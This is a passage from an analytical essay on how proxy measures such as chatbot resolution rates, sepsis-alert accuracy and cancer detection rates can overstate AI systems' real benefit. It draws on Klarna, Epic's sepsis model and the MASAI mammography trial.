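The containment rate equals the 70% resolution rate here because everyone who wanted a person got one and everyone else got an answer. Under Intercom's rules, both rates would rise to 75% if 50 of the 300 had asked for a person but not given the chatbot the information it requested.

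A month later, the shop contacts all 1,000 customers, and all of them reply.

| Group | Helped | Gave up | Acted on a wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 270 | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Left silently | 220 | 140 | 40 | 400 |
| Asked for more help | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| All customers | 790 | 140 | 70 | 1,000 |

The chatbot helped 490 people, or 49%. The 70% rate also counts 210 customers the chatbot did not help. The rate based on confirmations alone is too low because it leaves out the silent customers who had what they needed, who were more than half of that group. It also counts 30 people who thanked the chatbot for a wrong answer. These proportions are invented and could differ for other chatbots. For example, one that only gave out opening hours might have helped nearly everyone who left.

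The shop now makes the button for reaching a person harder to find. Of the 300 customers who need it, 100 still get through and 200 give up, and nothing else changes.

| | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate (confirmed and assumed) | 70% | 90% |
| Customers helped | 790 | 590 |
| Customers who gave up | 140 | 340 |
| Conversations for staff | 300 | 100 |
| Vendor's charge at $0.99 per resolution | $693 | $891 |

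The resolution rate rises by 20 percentage points, and 200 people are worse off than under the earlier version of the service. The vendor earns $198 more. The shop also appears to gain if a conversation with staff costs it more than 99 cents. The change would look like a success to anyone who saw only the resolution rate and the month's costs, much as the search engine bug did at Microsoft.

This gives managers with a resolution-rate target a reason to hide the button, which is the kind of pressure Goodhart's law describes. The shop also has some reason to keep the button visible, because it pays for false resolutions and customers who give up may shop elsewhere. But lost sales appear later than savings on staff, and the shop may not trace them to the chatbot.

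### Klarna and repeat inquiries

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, made some of the best-known claims about automated customer service. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot developed with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) reported that conversations took two minutes on average instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, apparently because the chatbot made fewer errors than people. Klarna expected the chatbot to improve its profit that year by $40 million.

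Repeat inquiries are a better measure than containment because they depend on what customers do after the conversation. A fall still has more than one explanation. If only people with an unsolved problem ask again, then:

repeat rate = share of customers with an unsolved problem × share of those customers who ask again

If 25% of customers are left with an unsolved problem and 80% of them ask again, the repeat rate is 20%. That rate could fall by 25%, to 15%, because the service improves and leaves only 18.75% of customers with an unsolved problem, 80% of whom still ask again. It could also fall to 15% because the service gets worse and leaves 30% with an unsolved problem, but only half of them ask again.

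*Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in which only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Many of the others might phone or email instead. A company's resolution rate may therefore depend heavily on whether it counts repeat inquiries in every channel or only in the chat window.

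Hogg's article does not specify which channels Klarna counted, how soon a second inquiry had to follow the first, or how many customers had their problem solved. The comparison of conversation times is also hard to interpret, because a two-minute conversation may end with an answer or with the customer giving up, and a chatbot that handles two thirds of the chats may be getting the easier ones.

Klarna had reasons to present the figures favourably. It had frozen hiring outside engineering, and Bloomberg had reported that the company was talking to banks about a stock market listing. Those reasons don't make the claims false, and faster answers do help people with simple questions. In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. That casts doubt on the idea that the chatbot could simply replace them, but it is weak evidence of how many customers the chatbot had failed.

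### Confident wrong answers

Customers who act on a wrong answer may have no reason to complain until it harms them. ABC News' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to refund a customer after its chatbot misstated its refund policy. A customer who receives a clear answer about refunds has no reason to ask for a person, so a log would normally show the conversation as resolved. The error came to light because the customer pursued a claim, which most people would probably not do over a modest sum.

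The article mainly covers a chatbot that New York City set up to advise small businesses. The chatbot wrongly indicated that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had bitten. The technology news outlet The Markup first reported the errors, and reporters who questioned the chatbot further got more wrong answers. The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that letting users find problems was a normal part of improving new technology.

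That argument works for errors that users can recognize, but a shop owner who asks a chatbot about employment law usually does not know the answer. The reporters found the errors by checking the replies against the law. Their method does not show how many business owners received the same advice or followed it. Finding that out would require the chatbot's logs and some contact with its users.

### Complaints and surveys

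Outside organizations hear from some of the customers whom a company's own figures miss. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American non-profit network that collects complaints and reviews about businesses, published a study in 2026 of those that mentioned artificial intelligence or automation. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* gives the yearly numbers:

| Year | Complaints | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
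| 2023 | 22,351 | 3,840 |
| 2024 | 25,372 | 6,061 |
| 2025 | 33,809 | 6,631 |

Complaints rose by 51% in two years. More than 90% of the reviews were negative, and many people said they could not solve a problem or reach a person. The study's headline totals of nearly 100,000 complaints and nearly 20,000 reviews exceed the sums of these columns, perhaps because they include part of 2026.

Quad Cities Business' *BBB survey finds consumers have negative sentiment for AI* (2026) concluded from this that most consumers are unhappy with how businesses use AI in customer service. The reviews cannot support that conclusion, because people choose whether to write one. Suppose the shop in the worked example has 100,000 conversations and helps 79,000 customers. If one in 1,000 of the customers it helped writes a positive review, and one in 20 of the others writes a negative one, it receives 79 positive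 reviews and 1,050 negative ones, so about 93% of its reviews are negative even though it helped 79% of its customers.

The rise in complaints is also hard to interpret without knowing how many automated conversations businesses held. There may have been many more in 2025 than in 2023, and customers may have become more likely to mention AI when they complained about something else. But many dissatisfied customers never contact the BBB, so the number of people with a problem could be higher than its total.

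Complaints are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) retells an anonymous public comment from a New Yorker who spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's automated phone system to leave a message about a prescription. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dosage, the caller's only options were to visit the pharmacy or go without the medicine. Nobody has verified the account, but it illustrates how a patient could hang up and go without medicine while the containment rate counts the call as a success.

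Surveys can reach people who never complain and people who avoid chatbots. In the Gartner survey from February and March 2026, 49% of customers were willing in principle to use a company's chatbot, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they contacted customer service. Gibson attributes the difference partly to earlier bad experiences. The survey figures alone are not enough to show this, because some companies offer no chatbot and some customers may not notice one.

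The survey also found that 87% of customers considered access to a person essential when a company uses generative AI for customer service. This is evidence of what customers want, but not of how often chatbots fail them, and what customers say they would do after a bad experience may differ from what they actually do.

### Checking the count against other records

Resolution rates cost almost nothing to collect and cover every conversation, whereas satisfaction surveys typically get answers for only 2–8% of conversations, according to Fin's guide. Resolution rates also improve on deflection rates, because the chatbot has to give an answer and a request for more help counts against it.

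A manager can use the figures to find specific faults. Sher recommends comparing how often Fin draws on a help article with how often those conversations end in a resolution. A large difference suggests that the article is incomplete or out of date. Some of the silent customers gave up, but that matters less for this comparison as long as their share is similar across articles. Week-to-week comparisons are also reasonable if the business has not changed how customers reach its staff or which questions it sends to the chatbot.

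Intercom also offers a Customer Experience score, which AI software assigns by assessing the conversation rather than surveying the customer. The software can detect an angry tone or a reply that missed the question. However, the transcript does not show whether a promised refund arrived, and if the software relies on the same faulty help article as the chatbot, it may accept the same wrong answer. Higher satisfaction ratings would not prove that customers were served better either, since people sometimes give good ratings to conversations that harm them.

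A business could learn more by adding records from outside the conversation.

| Addition | Harm it would expose | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact by chat, phone or email | Problems the chatbot marked as resolved but left unsolved | Customers who gave up entirely |
| Expert review of a random sample of transcripts | Wrong answers, including those that customers accepted | Whether anyone acted on them |
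| Follow-up calls to a random sample of customers | People who left in silence without help | People who do not respond, and losses they have not noticed |
| Refunds, disputes and closed accounts | Money lost and customers driven away | Losses that nobody pursues |

None of these has to cover every customer. In the worked example, the shop could call 100 of the 400 people who left silently. If 55 said they had got what they needed, the shop could estimate that about 55% of all 400 had, give or take ten percentage points. That would be enough to show that the 70% resolution rate was far too high. The estimate would be less accurate if many people did not answer, especially if the ones who had given up were less willing to talk.

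The expert reviewers should also check confirmed resolutions. In the example, 30 of the 70 people who acted on a wrong answer had told the chatbot it had helped, so a shop that audited only the silent customers would miss almost half of these errors.

The shop could find out whether hiding the button does harm by running an A/B test of the two versions and comparing refunds, disputes and later purchases. If it compared only resolution rates, the version that helps fewer people would look better.

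### New York City's proposed rules

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service, including chatbots and traditional phone menus. According to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, a business would have to tell customers at the start that they were dealing with an automated system and let them ask for a person in a single step, such as pressing a button. If no one was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer another way to get help from a person. The department would presume that a business with no way to reach a person was treating customers deceptively and unconscionably, unless the business could show otherwise.

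The proposal would also prohibit businesses from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that do not address their inquiries, or responding with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information", as quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Businesses could have to compensate affected customers, and fines would rise from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los "bucles sin salida"* (2026).

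Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. He argued that without a precise definition of failure, businesses would face more lawsuits. The different rates in the worked example show that this is hard to decide, but the difficulty applies mainly to the part of the proposal about bad answers. The duty to provide a way to reach a person is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can test the button without knowing whether anyone's problem was solved.

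But access to a person is only a proxy for help. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that employees will solve customers' problems if they must follow scripts or lack the authority to act, and he warns that the cost of compliance may raise prices. Where staff can help, a business that obeys the rule might serve customers better even as its resolution rate falls. The rate for the shop in the example would fall from 90% to 70% if it made its button easy to find again.

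The record-keeping requirements could matter as much as the button. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) notes that businesses would have to keep logs of every covered interaction for three years, along with yearly summaries of the data. The department recently created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build its cases. If it obtained a company's logs, it could draw its own random sample and compare the answers with the company's policies. It would still need refund records or contact with customers to learn what happened after the conversations.

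The rules were still a proposal on November 26, 2026. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reported that they would not apply to businesses under federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks, although National Law Review treats whether they would cover banks as an open question. A passenger with a case like the one against Air Canada probably could not rely on the rules.

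## Sepsis alerts: accuracy figures and timely warning

A medical prediction can be correct and still come too late to help. Hospitals face this problem with software that warns of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection. Sepsis affects about 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a page from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Doctors may not recognize it at first because its common signs, such as fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count, can resemble those of other conditions.

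Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. An alert is therefore useful mainly if it leads someone to start treatment sooner.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model combines vital signs, laboratory results and other data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

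Aquino, in the magazine CAP Today, describes a hospital where a pop-up warns clinicians that a patient is at risk of sepsis. The clinician can open a prepared set of orders, dismiss the warning because the symptoms do not fit, or answer that treatment is already under way. In the last case, the alert came too late to add anything.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. They found sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

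Michigan used an alert threshold of 6. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

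About seven in eight alerts were false, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. The 22 correct alerts per 1,000 hospitalizations overstate its value, because doctors had given most of those patients timely antibiotics. The study excluded hospitalizations in which staff could have seen an alert, so doctors had recognized sepsis in these patients without the model's help. Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 per 1,000 hospitalizations. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

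MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) misdescribed two of these figures. It described the AUROC as the share of patients the model classified correctly, but an AUROC measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients. It also reported that the model found only 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed. The 183 patients behind that figure were in fact 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. Clinicians treated at least 660 of the 2,552 in time, so the model must have found more than 7% of those who were not treated in time.

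False alarms can cause harm by distracting staff, and staff who routinely ignore alerts may also ignore the correct ones. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, recalled a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The software flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day, and Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

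### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study's conclusions, objecting that Michigan's low threshold would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true, but the threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed at 6. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC.

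Epic told MedCity News that the researchers had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model. This is a stronger objection, since a model trained at other hospitals may need adjusting to local patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan's results may therefore not apply everywhere. But the model also performed poorly at two county emergency departments in 2023, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

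Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on billing codes, and Wong told MedCity News that this amounts to predicting which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, partly combined with diagnostic codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. As with the cost label in care management, a model can predict its label well without predicting what doctors need to know.

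Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened. A prediction made shortly before then looks like an early warning, but the clinician may already have been ordering tests.

### Predictions after doctors suspect sepsis

Doctors often act before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. A hypothetical patient shows how this affects an evaluation.

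| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | A nurse records a fever and a fast pulse | 3 |
| 9:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 4 |
| 9:15 | The model recalculates the score using the new orders | 8 |
| 12:00 | Laboratory results complete the formal definition of sepsis | 9 |

With a threshold of 6, the alert appears at 9:15. A researcher who compares it with the formal onset at noon will credit the model with two hours and 45 minutes of warning, even though the doctor acted 15 minutes before the alert. This is a form of *label leakage*, which occurs when a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is meant to predict.

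*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affected the first version of Epic's model. The researchers used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis (lactate can build up in the blood during sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

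The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, removing more of the late predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

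The first row includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, which come too late to serve as warnings. The second row is the usual test, and its AUROC is close to the 0.63 from 2021. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) compared this result to a coin toss. The positive predictive value of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalizations with sepsis, so staff would have found about as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random.

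Besides leakage, the fall could reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier, when the record contains less information. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders when a doctor first suspected it, compared with 79 when the patient met the formal criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and relied on information such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall in Epic's model may therefore have come from the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest from its reliance on doctors' decisions.

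Doctors may also order a lactate test for reasons other than suspected sepsis, so an order is an imperfect sign of suspicion. But when the researchers removed only the predictions made after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55. The study used the same hospital as the 2021 validation and an overlapping period, so it helps explain the earlier result but is weak independent confirmation of it.

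### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. The developers also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. When the researchers removed predictions made after doctors suspected sepsis, it still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first relevant order, depending on the health system. The 2021 figures are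 therefore a poor guide to the current version. However, Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations still used the original, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

False alarms remain common. At thresholds chosen to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. At Michigan, 1,000 encounters would produce about 188 alerts, 25 of them correct, and the model would miss another 16 cases. The number of false alarms is roughly the same as in 2021, but the model detects a larger share of sepsis cases.

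The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42).

Sepsis-3 also depends partly on doctors' decisions, because the study counted an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A correct alert counted as a false alarm if nobody recognized the patient's sepsis. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that helped make it count as correct. The researchers acknowledged that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

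The formal onset of sepsis may also be too late a target for alerts. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. By that standard, an alert two hours before the formal onset is five hours late. Clinicians may recognize sepsis more easily in a prepared case than on a busy ward, so the gap could be smaller in practice.

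The choice of denominator also strongly affects the results. Researchers often use only each patient's highest score during their stay, but staff have to deal with alerts as they come. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once, but only 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The positive predictive value falls from 14.5% to 4%. In the four health systems, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

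### Studies that counted deaths

The 2026 validation was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives. That would require comparing what happens to patients with and without the alerts, because their effect depends partly on how staff respond. Staff may ignore a correct early alert, and even a mediocre alert may help if it makes them more attentive.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learned alert from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarizes the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the hospitals did not randomize which alerts got a quick response. Patients with obvious symptoms may have gotten one more often and also been easier to treat.

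Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Suppose also that a quick response does not affect whether any of them survives.

| Symptoms | Quick response | Deaths after quick response | Slow or no response | Deaths after slow or no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Vague | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
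| All | 1,200 | 160 (13.3%) | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower after a quick response, although responding quickly saved nobody. Adjustment can remove this distortion only if the records show how clear the symptoms were. The bias could also understate the benefit of a quick response, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients closest to death. Even a perfect adjustment would show only the benefit of responding quickly to an alert, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how its patients would do without alerts.

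*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared periods with and without an alert. The model, COMPOSER, sends alerts to nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. It marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate to reduce false alarms, and each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average. In response to more than half of the alerts, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

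Among patients with sepsis, 10.3% died in the 705 days before the alert's launch and 9.5% in the 145 days after it, a fall that corresponds to about 9 lives. The widely quoted reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives, compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% mortality that the researchers used a statistical model to estimate for the same period without the alert. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the modelled rise in mortality from 10.3% to 11.4%.

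The departments also recorded more sepsis cases a day after the launch, 7.9 (1,152 in total) compared with 7.2 (5,065 in total) before it. Based on the published percentages, about 0.74 of these patients died a day before the launch and 0.75 after it. The death rate therefore fell because the departments recorded more sepsis patients, while daily deaths hardly changed. The period after the launch ran from December to April, so winter infections could explain the extra cases, in which case the alert may have prevented a rise in deaths. Alternatively, the alert may have led doctors to test and treat milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Patients' severity at onset was similar in both periods, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

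The study had no comparison department that was without the alert during the same months, and the fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. It also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

Randomization can avoid some of these problems. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the design of SCREEN, a trial of a simpler electronic alert on 45 wards in five hospitals. At first the alert was hidden from staff on every ward, but the software recorded when it would have appeared. Every two months it became visible on another five wards, in random order. The main outcome was death in hospital from any cause within 90 days, so a change in how readily doctors diagnosed sepsis could not by itself alter the result. But the alert was visible on more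 wards in the later months, and some wards took COVID-19 patients during the trial, so the analysis had to separate the alert's effect from other changes over time.

Randomized evidence on machine-learned alerts is more limited. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a trial at one centre in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. This shows that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster antibiotics are only a proxy for survival. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a machine-learned alert reduced deaths, but the trial had only 142 patients.

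Boussina and colleagues also cite a small randomized test of Epic's own score at a single hospital. Patients whose care included the score had more days alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days. No one had reproduced the result elsewhere when they wrote, but it is a reason not to conclude from poor accuracy alone that an alert cannot help patients.

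## Cancer detection: more findings and better outcomes

Cancer screening takes much longer to judge than a sepsis alert, because a small tumour may take years to cause illness and some tumours never do. Researchers who test AI for screening therefore usually start with the *detection rate*, the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened.

A higher detection rate can be good or bad for patients. Some of the extra cancers would have grown and spread, and finding them early may save lives. Others are cases of *overdiagnosis*, which *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* defines as finding, through screening, a cancer that would not otherwise have been diagnosed in the person's lifetime. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy that do not benefit her.

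An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer under the microscope, unlike a false positive, which further tests show is not cancer. Doctors therefore cannot tell which patients did not need treatment. Researchers can only estimate how many there are by comparing groups, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates that range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

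In an invented example, standard screening finds 50 cancers among 10,000 women, and screening with AI finds 64. AI's detection rate would be the same whether the 14 extra cancers were dangerous or harmless.

| | Standard screening | AI, extra cancers dangerous | AI, extra cancers harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at this screening | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| Diagnosed before the next screening | 18 | 10 | 18 |
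| Found at the next screening | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 118 | 118 | 132 |
| Sensitivity of this screening | 74% | 86% | 78% |

The detection rate is 6.4 per 1,000 in both AI columns, but the second row differs. It counts *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* notes that they tend to have less favourable features than cancers found at screening. They are also closer to the harm that screening is meant to prevent, because each was diagnosed in a woman who had received a clear result.

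Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers. In the same study, radiologists looked again at the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed and that another 10 had left small but significant signs. In 19 cases they saw no signs, even though they knew that a cancer had followed.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers measured both detection and interval cancers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Sweden's national programme offers most women aged 40 to 74 a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

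In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to look at only after reading the image themselves. The radiologists made the final decision, and they called back only 39% of the women in the program's very highest risk category.

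The early results appear in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the published rates.

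| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. They found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives.

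The types of cancer help show whether the extra findings mattered. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues stress that both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had more of the aggressive triple-negative cancers (16 against 6). However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly. This mix is more reassuring than a rise in low-grade in situ cancers would have been, but some of the extra cancers may still have been overdiagnosed.

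The standard and AI groups had almost equal numbers of cancers at stage 2 or above, at 76 and 73. These made up about 29% of the cancers found in the standard group and 22% in the AI group. The share was lower in the AI group because more early cancers were found there, which increased the total. Finding more harmless cancers would lower the share in the same way, so it is a misleading measure of earlier diagnosis. For this reason, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* recommends counting advanced cancers per person randomized.

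### Interval cancers in MASAI

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* to standard reading, meaning that its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher, a margin they had set in advance. Equal rates would still have been useful to a health service short of radiologists, since the AI group needed many fewer readings.

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20.

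Many people have drawn a stronger conclusion from the result. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) credited AI with the 12% reduction, and the radiologist it interviewed called the improvement clinically relevant. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a European expert panel also viewed the trial favourably but noted that the reduction was not statistically significant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but numbers this small could easily differ by chance.

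The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI-supported reading: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Standard reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Such extra cancers raise sensitivity even if they are harmless, as in the last column of the invented example.

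The two kinds of cancer together total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Some of the 65 extra cancers probably have undetected counterparts in the standard group that later screening would find. Others may be overdiagnosed, and part of the difference may be chance. Researchers could learn more by following both groups through later screening rounds. If the standard group caught up, AI would mostly have found cancers sooner, whereas a lasting excess would point to overdiagnosis.

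MASAI's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. The trial also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country that calls back unusually few women, so the results may not apply to every programme.

Even so, this is much better evidence than a detection rate alone. The researchers chose a later outcome in advance and compared the early figure with it, and the two were broadly consistent. If AI had found more cancers only by picking up harmless ones while missing dangerous ones, interval cancers should have increased. They probably fell slightly, or at least did not rise much. The early figure exaggerated the benefit women could have felt within two years, since screening with AI found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval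 cancers.

### AI-assisted colonoscopy

Trials of AI in colonoscopy have not yet reached this stage. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors usually judge the quality of examinations by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

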